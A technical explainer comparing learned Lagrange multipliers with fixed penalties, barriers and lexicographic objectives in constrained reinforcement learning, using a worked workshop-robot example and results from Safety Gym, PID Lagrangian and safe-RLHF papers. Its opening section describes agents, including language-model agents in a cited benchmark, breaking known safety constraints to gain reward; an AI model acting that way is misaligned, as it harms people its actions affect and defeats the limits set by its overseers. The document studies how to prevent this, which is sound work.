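# Learned Lagrange multipliers compared with fixed safety penalties, barrier methods and lexicographic objectives

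## Reward, safety cost and a limit: the problem and the methods compared

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which counts or scores the harm the agent does. The aim is to get as much reward as possible while keeping the average safety cost under a limit. Researchers can give the cost a weight that is fixed in advance, or one that is adjusted during training, called a Lagrange multiplier. They can also use a barrier that steepens near the limit, or a lexicographic objective, which ranks safety strictly above reward.

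If an agent can finish its task faster through actions that sometimes cause damage, and training measures only the reward, the agent will learn those actions. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the profitable policy. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on the same environments by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reports this pattern in simulated robots. Standard algorithms that used only the reward reached high returns by taking unsafe actions, while algorithms that worked under a cost limit reached lower returns. The problem also concerns agents built on language models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint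 Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether such agents break a constraint they understand when doing so improves a performance indicator.

Designers have two reasons to keep the cost separate from the reward. Ray and colleagues point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A cost for striking a human also carries over between tasks, unlike the reward for assembling widgets. Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe, as a mistake in the reward can. Developers can learn cost functions from human data with the techniques they already use for rewards, which partly answers the objection, but none of the methods compared here corrects a badly specified cost.

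### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its expected return J_R(π) is the total reward of an episode, averaged over many episodes, and its expected safety cost J_C(π) is the same average for the safety cost. Many papers discount later steps, so that a reward or cost at step t counts only γ^t times its face value for some γ below 1. The cost limit d is a number that a person chooses. The constrained problem is then:

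maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Recent papers such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still build on the formulation Eitan Altman published in 1999.

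In the Safety Gym experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the safety cost, and the limit is 25 per episode. A robot that meets the limit may therefore do something unsafe on up to 2.5% of its steps, on average.

A limit on average cost can allow rare but severe failures. A robot that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and unsafely at all 1,000 steps of the fortieth also has an average cost of 25. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, neither the Lagrangian methods nor the main trust-region alternative guarantees safety in each single trajectory. Stricter limits can cap the probability of a costly episode, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in every state separately. For language models, the natural requirement would be that no response is harmful, but *Provably Convergent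 Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes that problem as hard to solve with neural networks and notes that many earlier works relax it to a limit on the expected cost. This comparison uses the expected-cost limit throughout because that is the problem the learned multiplier addresses.

Training commonly uses a policy-gradient method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The method estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy averages from the same state. A second network, the critic, predicts this average. The method then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in steps small enough to keep the new policy close to the old one.

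*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of the Lagrangian method, defines a value function and an advantage for the safety cost exactly as for the reward. PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO with a learned multiplier, learns one value function for reward and another for cost (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026). The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, also lists separate updates for a reward critic and a cost critic. The policy update uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, where λ is the current weight on the cost. Keeping the critics separate lets the algorithm combine them at any weight, whereas a single critic for the blended score would go out of date each time λ changed.

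### The Lagrangian and the price of the limit

The Lagrangian brings the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training maximises L over policies and minimises it over the multiplier λ. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The minimum of L over λ is therefore the return for a feasible policy and minus infinity for any other. Maximising this minimum over policies is the same as solving the constrained problem.

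Ray and colleagues write the problem in this order, with the choice of policy on the outside. Many other papers put the multiplier on the outside. Whether the order matters is related to the question of when a fixed weight can replace a constraint. In practice, the algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

The value of λ at the solution, written λ*, has a concrete meaning. Consider the trade-off frontier, the curve of the best achievable return at each level of safety cost, and write R(c) for its height at cost c. Along this curve the Lagrangian equals R(c) − λ(c − d). If the frontier is smooth and flattens as the cost grows, that expression peaks where the slope R′(c) equals λ. For the peak to fall exactly at the limit, λ has to equal the slope there:

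λ* = R′(d)

So λ* is the reward gained per unit of extra allowed cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the slope in the same way on frontiers they measured for eight simulated tasks. A steep slope means that the limit is restrictive and that tightening it slightly loses a lot of return. In a task where a simple robot earns reward for circling, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so tightening the limit sacrifices more return below that point. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly explains that a high multiplier at the optimum means the agent gives up much reward to reduce the cost. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit, λ* is zero.

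### A running example

One small example is enough to compare all the methods. Suppose that a robot carries parts across a workshop, and that a run has cost 1 if the robot hits something and cost 0 if it does not. The average cost c then lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of runs with a collision. Faster driving brings more reward and more collisions, and the best return at average cost c is

R(c) = 2√c

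A robot that never collides earns 0, and one that collides on every run earns 2. The workshop sets the limit at d = 0.25, one collision in four runs. (The figure is generous for a real workshop, but it keeps the arithmetic clean.)

Since the return rises with c, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit, c = 0.25, and a return of 2√0.25 = 1. The slope of the frontier is R′(c) = 1/√c, which equals 2 at c = 0.25, so λ* = 2. This is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is raised slightly. At d = 0.26, for example, the best return is about 1.02, so allowing 0.01 of extra cost adds just under 0.02 to the return. With λ = 2, the Lagrangian is 2√c − 2(c − 0.25), which also reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 0.25.

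The price is steeper where the limit is tighter. At d = 0.04 the best return falls to 0.4 and λ* rises to 5.

### The objectives side by side

The table gives each method's objective and the quantities a person must choose. The constants w, κ and μ are positive, and the dual step size determines how far the multiplier moves at each update for a given violation.

| Method | Objective | Chosen by a person |
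|---|---|---|
| Constrained problem (the target) | maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d | d |
| Learned multiplier | maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d) over policies, while λ ≥ 0 adapts to the violation | d, dual step size |
| Fixed weighted-sum penalty | maximise J_R − w·J_C | w |
| Rectified penalty | maximise J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d) | d, κ |
| Log barrier | maximise J_R + μ·log(d − J_C), for J_C < d | d, μ |
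| Lexicographic objective | minimise J_C, then maximise J_R among the policies that tie | the order, and what counts as a tie |

People often call both the weighted sum and the rectified penalty "a fixed penalty", and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The weighted sum penalizes every unit of cost, while the rectified penalty applies only to cost above the limit. With both coefficients at 2 in the running example, a policy at cost 0.10 loses 0.2 under the weighted sum and nothing under the rectified penalty. A policy at cost 0.35 loses 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. So only the weighted sum rewards the robot for lowering its cost further once it is below the limit.

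The limit also does not appear in the weighted sum. If λ is fixed, the term λd in the Lagrangian is a constant and does not affect which policy is best, so a weighted sum is equivalent to the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this point in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. They criticise only the weighted sum and exempt classical penalties on the violation, which they call principled. Their objections therefore do not apply to rectified penalties, so a defence of fixed penalties that relies on the rectified kind does not answer them.

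The rectified penalty in the table applies to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. It is easy to write code that instead computes the excess for each episode and then averages, which gives a different penalty. In the workshop, a policy that collides in exactly a quarter of its runs has an average cost equal to the limit, so the excess is zero. But each run with a collision exceeds the limit by 0.75, so the per-episode excess averages 0.1875 over all runs. Training on the per-episode excess would push the robot well away from a policy that the limit allows.

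### What "better" can mean

A claim that one of these methods is better than another can refer to at least four different things.

It may mean that the trained policy ends closer to the limit. However, methods can compare differently depending on whether we measure their distance from the limit or only check that they meet it. Spoor and colleagues consider a method for best only if its average cost satisfies the limit. In one navigation task with a limit of 25, no method qualified, although a fixed weight finished at 25.48 and a simple learned multiplier at 25.52. Both exceeded the limit by much less than the variation between runs. Ray and colleagues measure the violation as max(0, J_C − d), which ignores how far a cost falls below the limit, and they rank every agent that breaks the limit beneath every agent that keeps it.

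A method can bring the cost close to the limit and still train a poor policy. Suppose that one method leaves the workshop robot with cost 0.24 and return 0.70, and another leaves it with cost 0.20 and return 0.89. The first policy is closer to the limit, but the second does less harm and gets a higher return, because it lies on the frontier and the first lies well below it.

The comparison may instead concern violations during training. Ray and colleagues propose measuring these by the cost rate, the sum of all costs over training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. A workshop robot whose cost alternates between 0.05 and 0.45 has the same average as one that stays at 0.25, though it spends half its training far above the limit. Violations during training matter more on a real shop floor, where collisions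 do real damage, than in a simulator, where they damage nothing and a developer may reasonably look only at the final policy.

Finally, "better" may mean needing fewer training runs to get an acceptable policy. Ramirez and colleagues argue that methods should be compared by the total computation needed to reach a solution, because a single run with a fixed coefficient takes little computation but a search for the right coefficient repeats the whole run for each value tried. The number of runs depends on how exact the result has to be. A developer who will accept any collision rate between 0.10 and 0.25 may find a suitable coefficient on the first attempt, but one who needs to land within 0.01 of the limit probably will not.

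## The case for learning the multiplier during training

The workshop manager can say that the robot may collide on at most a quarter of its runs. To train with a fixed weight, the manager would also need to know that a unit of cost is worth 2 units of reward at that limit, which depends on a frontier nobody has measured yet. Advocates of the learned multiplier ask the developer only for the limit and let training find the weight. Ramirez and colleagues add that a limit is in the same units as the cost, so it keeps its meaning on a new task or with a larger network. A fixed weight balances the cost against one particular reward, so a value that works for one task or network may fail for another.

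An adaptive weight can also change as the agent learns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that how strongly reward pushes cost up changes during training. A robot that can barely steer gains little from speed, while a skilled one gains a lot and may need a heavier weight to restrain it. A fixed weight that suits the finished policy can therefore be wrong for most of the run.

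### One update, step by step

The standard procedure, dual ascent, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the safety cost over the batch to estimate J_C.
3. It moves the multiplier by the dual step size η times the violation, and replaces a negative result with zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
4. It updates the policy with the new λ.

Clipping the multiplier at zero matters because a negative weight would reward the agent for doing harm. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not change the policy too much in one step.

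In the workshop, the best policy for a given λ maximises 2√c − λc, so its cost is c = 1/λ², or 1 if λ is below 1. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 2, and the developer retrains the policy to its optimum after every change to λ.

| Round | λ in use | Cost | Return | Cost above the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.89 |
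| 3 | 1.89 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

From here each update roughly halves the remaining distance to λ* = 2, a value that nobody had to supply.

The robot also breaks the limit in every round, and some violation is unavoidable with this rule. Starting from zero, λ can rise only while the cost is above the limit. Each update adds η times the excess, so the excesses must add up to λ*/η, which is 1 here, before λ reaches λ*. A larger step size reduces that total, and so does starting λ closer to 2. But Ramirez and colleagues concede that any nonzero starting value is a hand-picked coefficient, though training can correct it.

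The multiplier is also a diagnostic. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing, which gives a developer who monitors it reason to suspect a problem with the limit or the environment.

### Why the cost oscillates

The workshop calculation lets the policy adapt fully after each change in λ. Real training takes only a few policy steps between multiplier updates, which makes λ and the cost oscillate. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The large λ then pushes the cost well below the limit. λ falls until the cost returns to the limit, and by then λ is too small to stop the cost from exceeding the limit again. The oscillation in λ lags the oscillation in the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

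Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. A controller adjusts an input (here λ) to hold a measurement (here the average cost) at a chosen value. The standard update sets λ from the sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A 90-degree lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem with strict limits, for a required safety probability of 0.999. With a collision limit of 0.001 and a step size of 2, a single terrible round in the workshop raises λ by almost 2, but a round without any collision lowers it by only 0.002. The robot would need about a thousand perfect rounds to undo that increase, and it would drive far too cautiously until then. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues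 slow or stop the summation while the violation is large.

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is the full PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current violation J_C − d, and I is the running sum of violations, which the algorithm keeps at zero or above. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the standard update with K_I as the dual step size.

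The proportional term reduces overshoot by lowering λ as the violation shrinks. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the robot's cost falls from 0.35 to 0.30. With K_I = 2, the integral term still raises λ by 0.1, because the cost remains too high. With K_P = 4, the proportional term lowers λ by 0.2, because the violation has shrunk by 0.05. Together, the two terms lower λ by 0.1 before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is climbing, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation occurs.

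The integral term is necessary because a purely proportional rule gives λ = 0 at the limit, which removes the penalty that would hold the policy there. In the workshop with K_P = 10, such a rule settles at a cost of about 0.41.

A little calculus shows where the damping comes from. Let the cost move in the direction that improves the Lagrangian, c′ = 1/√c − λ, and let the multiplier follow λ′ = K_I(c − 0.25) + K_P·c′. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives, near the limit,

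c″ + (4 + K_P)·c′ + K_I·(c − 0.25) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. K_I sets the stiffness, and the friction is K_P plus 4, where the 4 measures how sharply the frontier bends at the limit. If K_I is 100 and K_P is zero, the cost swings across the limit, and each swing is about half as large as the one before. Raising K_P to 16 is just enough to stop the swings. A straight frontier would contribute no friction, so without a proportional term the swings would never die out. A frontier that bends the other way would contribute negative friction, and Ramirez and colleagues give a small concave problem of that kind on which plain updates fail to converge and damped ones succeed.

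### Safety Gym results and later comparisons

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four Safety Gym tasks. The simplest used a point-like robot with a cost limit of 25, and the hardest used a four-legged robot with twelve joints and a cost limit of 200. On the hardest task, with K_I = 0.01, the standard update made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations.

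They then summed, over all of training, the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, and averaged four runs per setting. Proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced this total on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. On a walking task with a limit of 50, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.

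A fast integral controller also removes the swings, but it loses reward. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, λ jumped between extremes and the long-run return fell. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent kept learning from the reward. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the hardest task. When the experimenters raised the point robot's limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, it also made the cost climb more gradually. (Stooke and colleagues separately rescale the cost gradient, so that the same gains work when the reward changes scale.)

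Later comparisons are mixed. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested both versions on eight tasks, four of them from Safety Gym. The mean cost met the limit in every case. PID earned lower returns than the plain multiplier on all four Safety Gym tasks (11.3 against 16.2 on the point robot's goal task), but did better on three of the other four. The uncertainty is large (the 95% intervals for that goal task overlap), and Dai and colleagues were proposing a rival method. They attribute PID's difficulties to its sensitivity to the three gains.

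*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists archived runs of PID and the plain multiplier on HASARD, a suite of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which the agent sees only images. PID earned more reward in all 18 settings. Its mean cost exceeded the limit in 9 of them, never by more than 5%, while the plain multiplier's exceeded it in 15. So the case for damping the cost is good, but whether PID also raises the return probably depends on how well its gains are chosen.

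### Guarantees for damped updates

The augmented Lagrangian, an older remedy dating from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, so the policy update weights the cost by max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d)) instead of λ, for some positive constant ρ. A new violation raises this weight immediately, before λ has had time to grow. Dai and colleagues added this penalty to PPO and proved that, above some finite ρ, the augmented problem has the same optimal policies as the constrained one. In their experiments, the method's return matched or exceeded the plain multiplier's on all eight tasks. On the point robot's goal task, its return was 23.6 at a mean cost of 24.3.

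This weight is closely related to PI control, which is PID without the derivative term. At each update, λ grows by η times the current violation and the added term grows by ρ times the change in the violation, so the total weight follows the PI rule with K_I = η and K_P = ρ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two algorithms produce identical sequences of solutions when the constraint is an equality and the starting values match. For an inequality such as J_C ≤ d, the sequences can differ because the algorithms clip at zero in different places, but both algorithms are stable at the same solutions.

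This gives PI control guarantees that it had lacked. If K_P is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, it converges to any local solution that satisfies standard regularity conditions, provided that it starts nearby, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The oscillations disappear above a finite value of K_P, but nobody can compute that value without knowing the solution. Choosing a very large K_P to be safe can slow convergence. In the workshop equation with K_I = 100, raising K_P from 16 to 196 makes the slowest part of the error fade twenty times more slowly, which is slower than with no proportional term.

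These proofs assume a single policy step per multiplier update. If there are more, PI control optimises the plain Lagrangian with a frozen λ from the second step onwards. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch between multiplier updates, so the proofs do not cover those runs. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for training with several policy steps per multiplier update.

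Standard guarantees for plain updates often apply to the average of all the policies visited during training, but a developer deploys the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem that is linear in both the policy and the multiplier. Each plain update moves the policy and multiplier slightly further from the solution, in an outward spiral, even though the average of their positions converges.

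Li and colleagues' optimistic method predicts how the policy and the multiplier will change, then corrects both. They prove that the last policy approaches the optimum and that the bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, that the starting model gives every response some probability, and that the probability of each response can be adjusted freely. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the approximation error.

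They also trained a language model with seven billion parameters, using large step sizes chosen to destabilise the plain method. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, and the plain version ended with worse safety scores. The policy update was ordinary PPO, and the update to the logarithm of λ used twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which has the form of PI control with equal gains. The result supports damping when step sizes are large, but it is weak evidence that plain updates fail at the step sizes a careful developer would choose.

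### Computing the weight afresh

Structural Dual Adaptation, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, abandons the running sum. They begin from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ is all or nothing: zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value if it is above. They replace this jump with a smooth response, which a short search computes from each new batch:

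λ = β(c + m − d), kept between zero and a maximum

Here c is the average cost, β is a constant, and m is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. Because the cost enters twice, λ can become positive before the policy breaks the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, this happens when that cost reaches half the limit.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 38.7% of training updates were above the limit with the plain multiplier and 6.7% with Yu and colleagues' method, while the final rewards were almost equal. On a two-legged robot, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Yu and colleagues did not include PID in these measurements. On HASARD, their method was the only one whose mean cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. That comparison is between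 five new runs and archived ones, and part of the difference comes from keeping the cost well below the limit. In one setting, the mean cost was 12.8 and the limit was 50. Even so, the reward there was more than twice PID's, so PID's policy must have been far below the frontier.

However, without a running sum, nothing forces the remaining violation to zero. If m gives every episode equal weight, the workshop robot settles at the limit only for β = 8. With β = 4 it settles near 0.34, and with β = 16 near 0.20. Yu and colleagues prove convergence for policies small enough to write out as a table, provided the policy and the multiplier do not react too strongly to each other. But their proof that the end point solves the constrained problem requires a β matched to the optimal multiplier, which training was supposed to find. The dependence on β may be mild in practice, since the final cost on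 Ant stayed below the limit for every β they tried from 0.1 upwards.

### A limit that other people can check

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints on grounds that do not depend on how well any algorithm converges. A stated limit is a claim about the trained model that is either true or false. An auditor can test it, a customer can dispute it, and a developer who wants to relax it has to change a number that everyone understands. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. In the workshop, cutting the fixed weight from 2 to 1.8 raises the collision rate from 25% to about 31%, though the weight is not expressed in terms of collisions. Ramirez and colleagues worry about a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe responses but ends up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having written down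 that trade.

This is a good argument for publishing limits but a weaker one for any particular training method. A developer can announce a limit of 25%, train with a fixed weight, measure the collision rate and reject any policy that exceeds the limit. An auditor would then have the same claim to test. A learned multiplier also does not protect the public from a developer who secretly raises d. It does make training aim at the announced limit, so the developer has less reason to settle for a policy that almost complies. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it in deployment, so the auditor has to test on new cases whichever method the developer used.

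Proponents of learned multipliers limit their case to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may better describe soft preferences, one objective among several, and proxy measures with no clear threshold. If the workshop manager would accept a few more collisions for a large enough gain in output, a hard limit at 25% misstates what the manager wants.

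## The case for a fixed penalty

A developer who chooses the coefficient w in advance trains the policy on a single score whose definition never changes. In the weighted-sum form, this score is the reward at each step minus w times the safety cost at that step. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it as an ordinary reward, and one critic is enough, whereas a learned multiplier needs two.

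A constant weight also makes training easier to reproduce and debug. Two runs with the same coefficient optimise the same objective, so a developer can compare their scores directly, and a falling score suggests a fault. With a learned multiplier, the penalised score can fall just because λ has risen. Resuming an interrupted run with a learned multiplier also requires restoring λ and, for a PID controller, its running sum and last measurement. A constant weight cannot lag behind the cost, so it cannot cause the oscillation that PID controllers are designed to damp. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe learned multipliers as hard to use in practice in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because the results depend on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

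The penalty also acts at full strength from the first update, whereas a multiplier that starts at zero grows only when the constraint is violated. With a fixed weight of 2, the workshop robot reaches the limit the first time the developer trains it to its optimum.

Speed is a weaker argument for a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues say fixed weights are popular partly because each step takes little computation, but in their two timing tests a learned multiplier lengthened training by only about 5% and 2%.

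### The weighted sum

A fixed weight w acts like a frozen multiplier, so the workshop robot's collision rate is 1/w² and its return is 2/w. A weight of 2 exactly meets the collision limit of 0.25. A weight of 1.8 raises the rate to 0.31, while a weight of 4 cuts it to 0.06 but halves the return. A small percentage error in the weight causes about twice that percentage error in the collision rate.

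This sensitivity matters less when the harm is known in the same units as the reward. Suppose that each collision causes 4 units of damage. A weight of 4 then trains the robot on exactly what the workshop cares about, which is reward minus damage. The robot earns a reward of 0.5 and causes 0.25 units of damage on average, for a net gain of 0.25. A learned multiplier with the collision limit at 0.25 would instead produce a robot that uses its whole allowance of collisions, earning 1 and causing 1 unit of damage, for a net gain of zero. When the damage per collision is known, the weighted sum is the better objective, and the developer can still check afterwards that the policy meets the limit.

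However, limits often come from a regulator or a safety standard, and nobody has a figure for how much reward a violation should subtract. Zhang and colleagues reject penalties added directly to the reward because each penalty size defines a different problem, and little theory connects that size to the resulting level of safety. In one of their test tasks, for example, a simulated agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb, a weighted sum with a weight of 1. Ordinary PPO trained on this reward avoided some bombs but still exceeded the limit.

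### The exact-penalty property

With the rectified penalty, the workshop robot maximises

2√c − κ·max(0, c − 0.25)

Below the limit there is no penalty, and the return rises with c, so the best policy has a collision rate of at least 0.25. Above the limit, the slope of the objective is 1/√c − κ, which starts at 2 − κ and decreases as the frontier flattens. If κ is 2 or more, the objective therefore falls everywhere above the limit, and the best collision rate is 0.25 whether κ is 2, 4 or 1,000. If κ is 1.5, the objective keeps rising past the limit until 1/√c = 1.5, which gives a rate of 0.44. A rectified penalty that is too small therefore gives the same collision rate as a weighted sum with the same coefficient.

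Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact, because a finite coefficient makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solution. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a chain of inequalities. Let π* be the best permitted policy. For any policy π and any κ of at least λ*,

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π) − λ*·max(0, J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d)
≤ J_R(π*)

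The first step lowers the coefficient. The second drops the rectification, which cannot lower the score, because a policy below the limit now gets a bonus. The third holds because π* maximises the Lagrangian when the multiplier is λ*. The penalty for π* is zero, so its penalised score is J_R(π*), and no policy can score higher.

Zhang and colleagues derive the third step from first-order optimality conditions, which are sufficient for convex problems but not for neural networks in general. If the frontier is not concave, κ must be at least the slope of the steepest straight line from the constrained solution to any higher-cost point on the frontier, and this slope can be greater than λ*. The theorem also allows κ to equal λ*, but some forbidden policies then tie with π* if the frontier is straight above the limit. A slightly larger κ breaks the tie.

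Exactness removes the need to know λ*, but the developer still needs an upper bound on it. Any policy with a margin below the limit supplies one, provided that π* maximises the Lagrangian. If such a policy has return R_s and cost C_s, its Lagrangian score R_s + λ*(d − C_s) is at most J_R(π*), so

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − R_s) / (d − C_s)

A parked robot has no collisions and earns 0, and no workshop robot can earn more than 2, so λ* is at most 2/0.25 = 8. This bound is four times the true value, but a rectified penalty with κ = 8 still puts the best policy exactly at the collision limit of 0.25. A weighted sum with the same coefficient would give a collision rate of 0.016.

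Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. They also argue for limits that outsiders can check, which even supports the rectified penalty. Because the limit d appears in the objective, a developer who wants to relax the requirement has to change d or visibly fail to meet it.

### A bound from the range of rewards

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply the rectified penalty to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward fitted to people's preferences between answers. Pandit and colleagues add a classifier that scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and penalise the amount by which the average score exceeds d.

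Their theorem replaces the unknown λ* with the size of the rewards. Let R_max bound the absolute reward of any answer, and let ε be how far the developer will let the average cost exceed the limit d. If κ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy.

The proof compares the best permitted policy with the optimal policy for the penalised problem. The first incurs no penalty, so the second must earn at least as much reward. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε loses more than κε, which is at least R_max, so its penalised score is negative. According to the proof, the best permitted policy scores at least zero and therefore beats it. But the theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max, so the best permitted policy may also have a negative score. Doubling the bound on κ to 2R_max/ε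 closes this gap.

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the frontier, and a developer can usually find or impose a bound on the reward. However, the resulting coefficient can be much larger than necessary. Workshop rewards are never negative, so κ = R_max/ε is sufficient there. This gives κ = 40 for a tolerated excess of 0.05 and κ = 200 for 0.01, although κ = 2 already gives no excess. The guarantee also concerns average harm, and it applies only if training finds the best policy for the penalised objective.

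Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they use "a fixed moderate λ" (their symbol for κ) and that their algorithm uses no information about R_max. They chose the value by trying several, and the model lost much of its helpfulness when the coefficient was 30. A moderate coefficient may well be enough, as it is in the workshop, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the models they trained.

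Supporters of a fixed penalty also object that the guarantees for learned multipliers hold only on average over training. Li and colleagues later proved a guarantee for the last policy that training produces, which weakens this objection, at least under the proof's assumptions.

The theorem fits better when the trained model generates several candidate answers and a program selects one. Pandit and colleagues subtract κ times each answer's own excess over the limit from its reward, then select the answer with the highest score. If at least one candidate is under the limit, the selected answer exceeds it by at most ε, given the same bound on κ and the same condition on negative rewards. A very large κ does no harm here because selection involves no gradients. With a large enough κ, the program picks the highest-reward candidate among those that meet the limit.

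### Penalising each run separately

During training, a penalty on average cost cannot be included in the reward for a single run, because one run is not enough to determine the average. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) instead penalise each run whose own cost exceeds the limit. They add the cost so far to what the agent observes, so that standard algorithms can treat the penalty as ordinary reward. The penalty is κ times the run's total cost, including the part below the limit.

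Jiang and colleagues prove that a finite κ is enough to satisfy the limit on expected cost. The numerator of their bound is the best return without any limit minus the best return when every run must stay within the limit. The denominator is d minus the most that runs within the limit can contribute to the average cost. For the workshop this gives 2/0.25 = 8, the same as the bound above.

The resulting policies are very different, though. Every workshop run with a collision exceeds the limit and is penalized by κ, so the method is again equivalent to the weighted sum. With κ = 8, the robot has a collision rate of 0.016 and a return of 0.25, although the limit allows a return of 1. As κ grows without bound, the method forbids any run over the limit. That suits one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty, but it is much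 stricter than a limit on the average. To avoid excessive caution, they multiply κ by 0.95 during training whenever all recent runs have stayed within the limit, down to a minimum value, so the coefficient is no longer fixed.

### Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization

P3O, the algorithm Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the penalty on average cost and adds it to PPO. After each batch, P3O estimates how changing the policy would affect reward and cost. It then updates the policy to increase the estimated reward minus κ times any estimated excess cost over the limit. PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive for large policy changes, applies to both estimates. P3O needs a separate cost critic, so the rectified penalty is less simple than the weighted sum, which needs only one critic.

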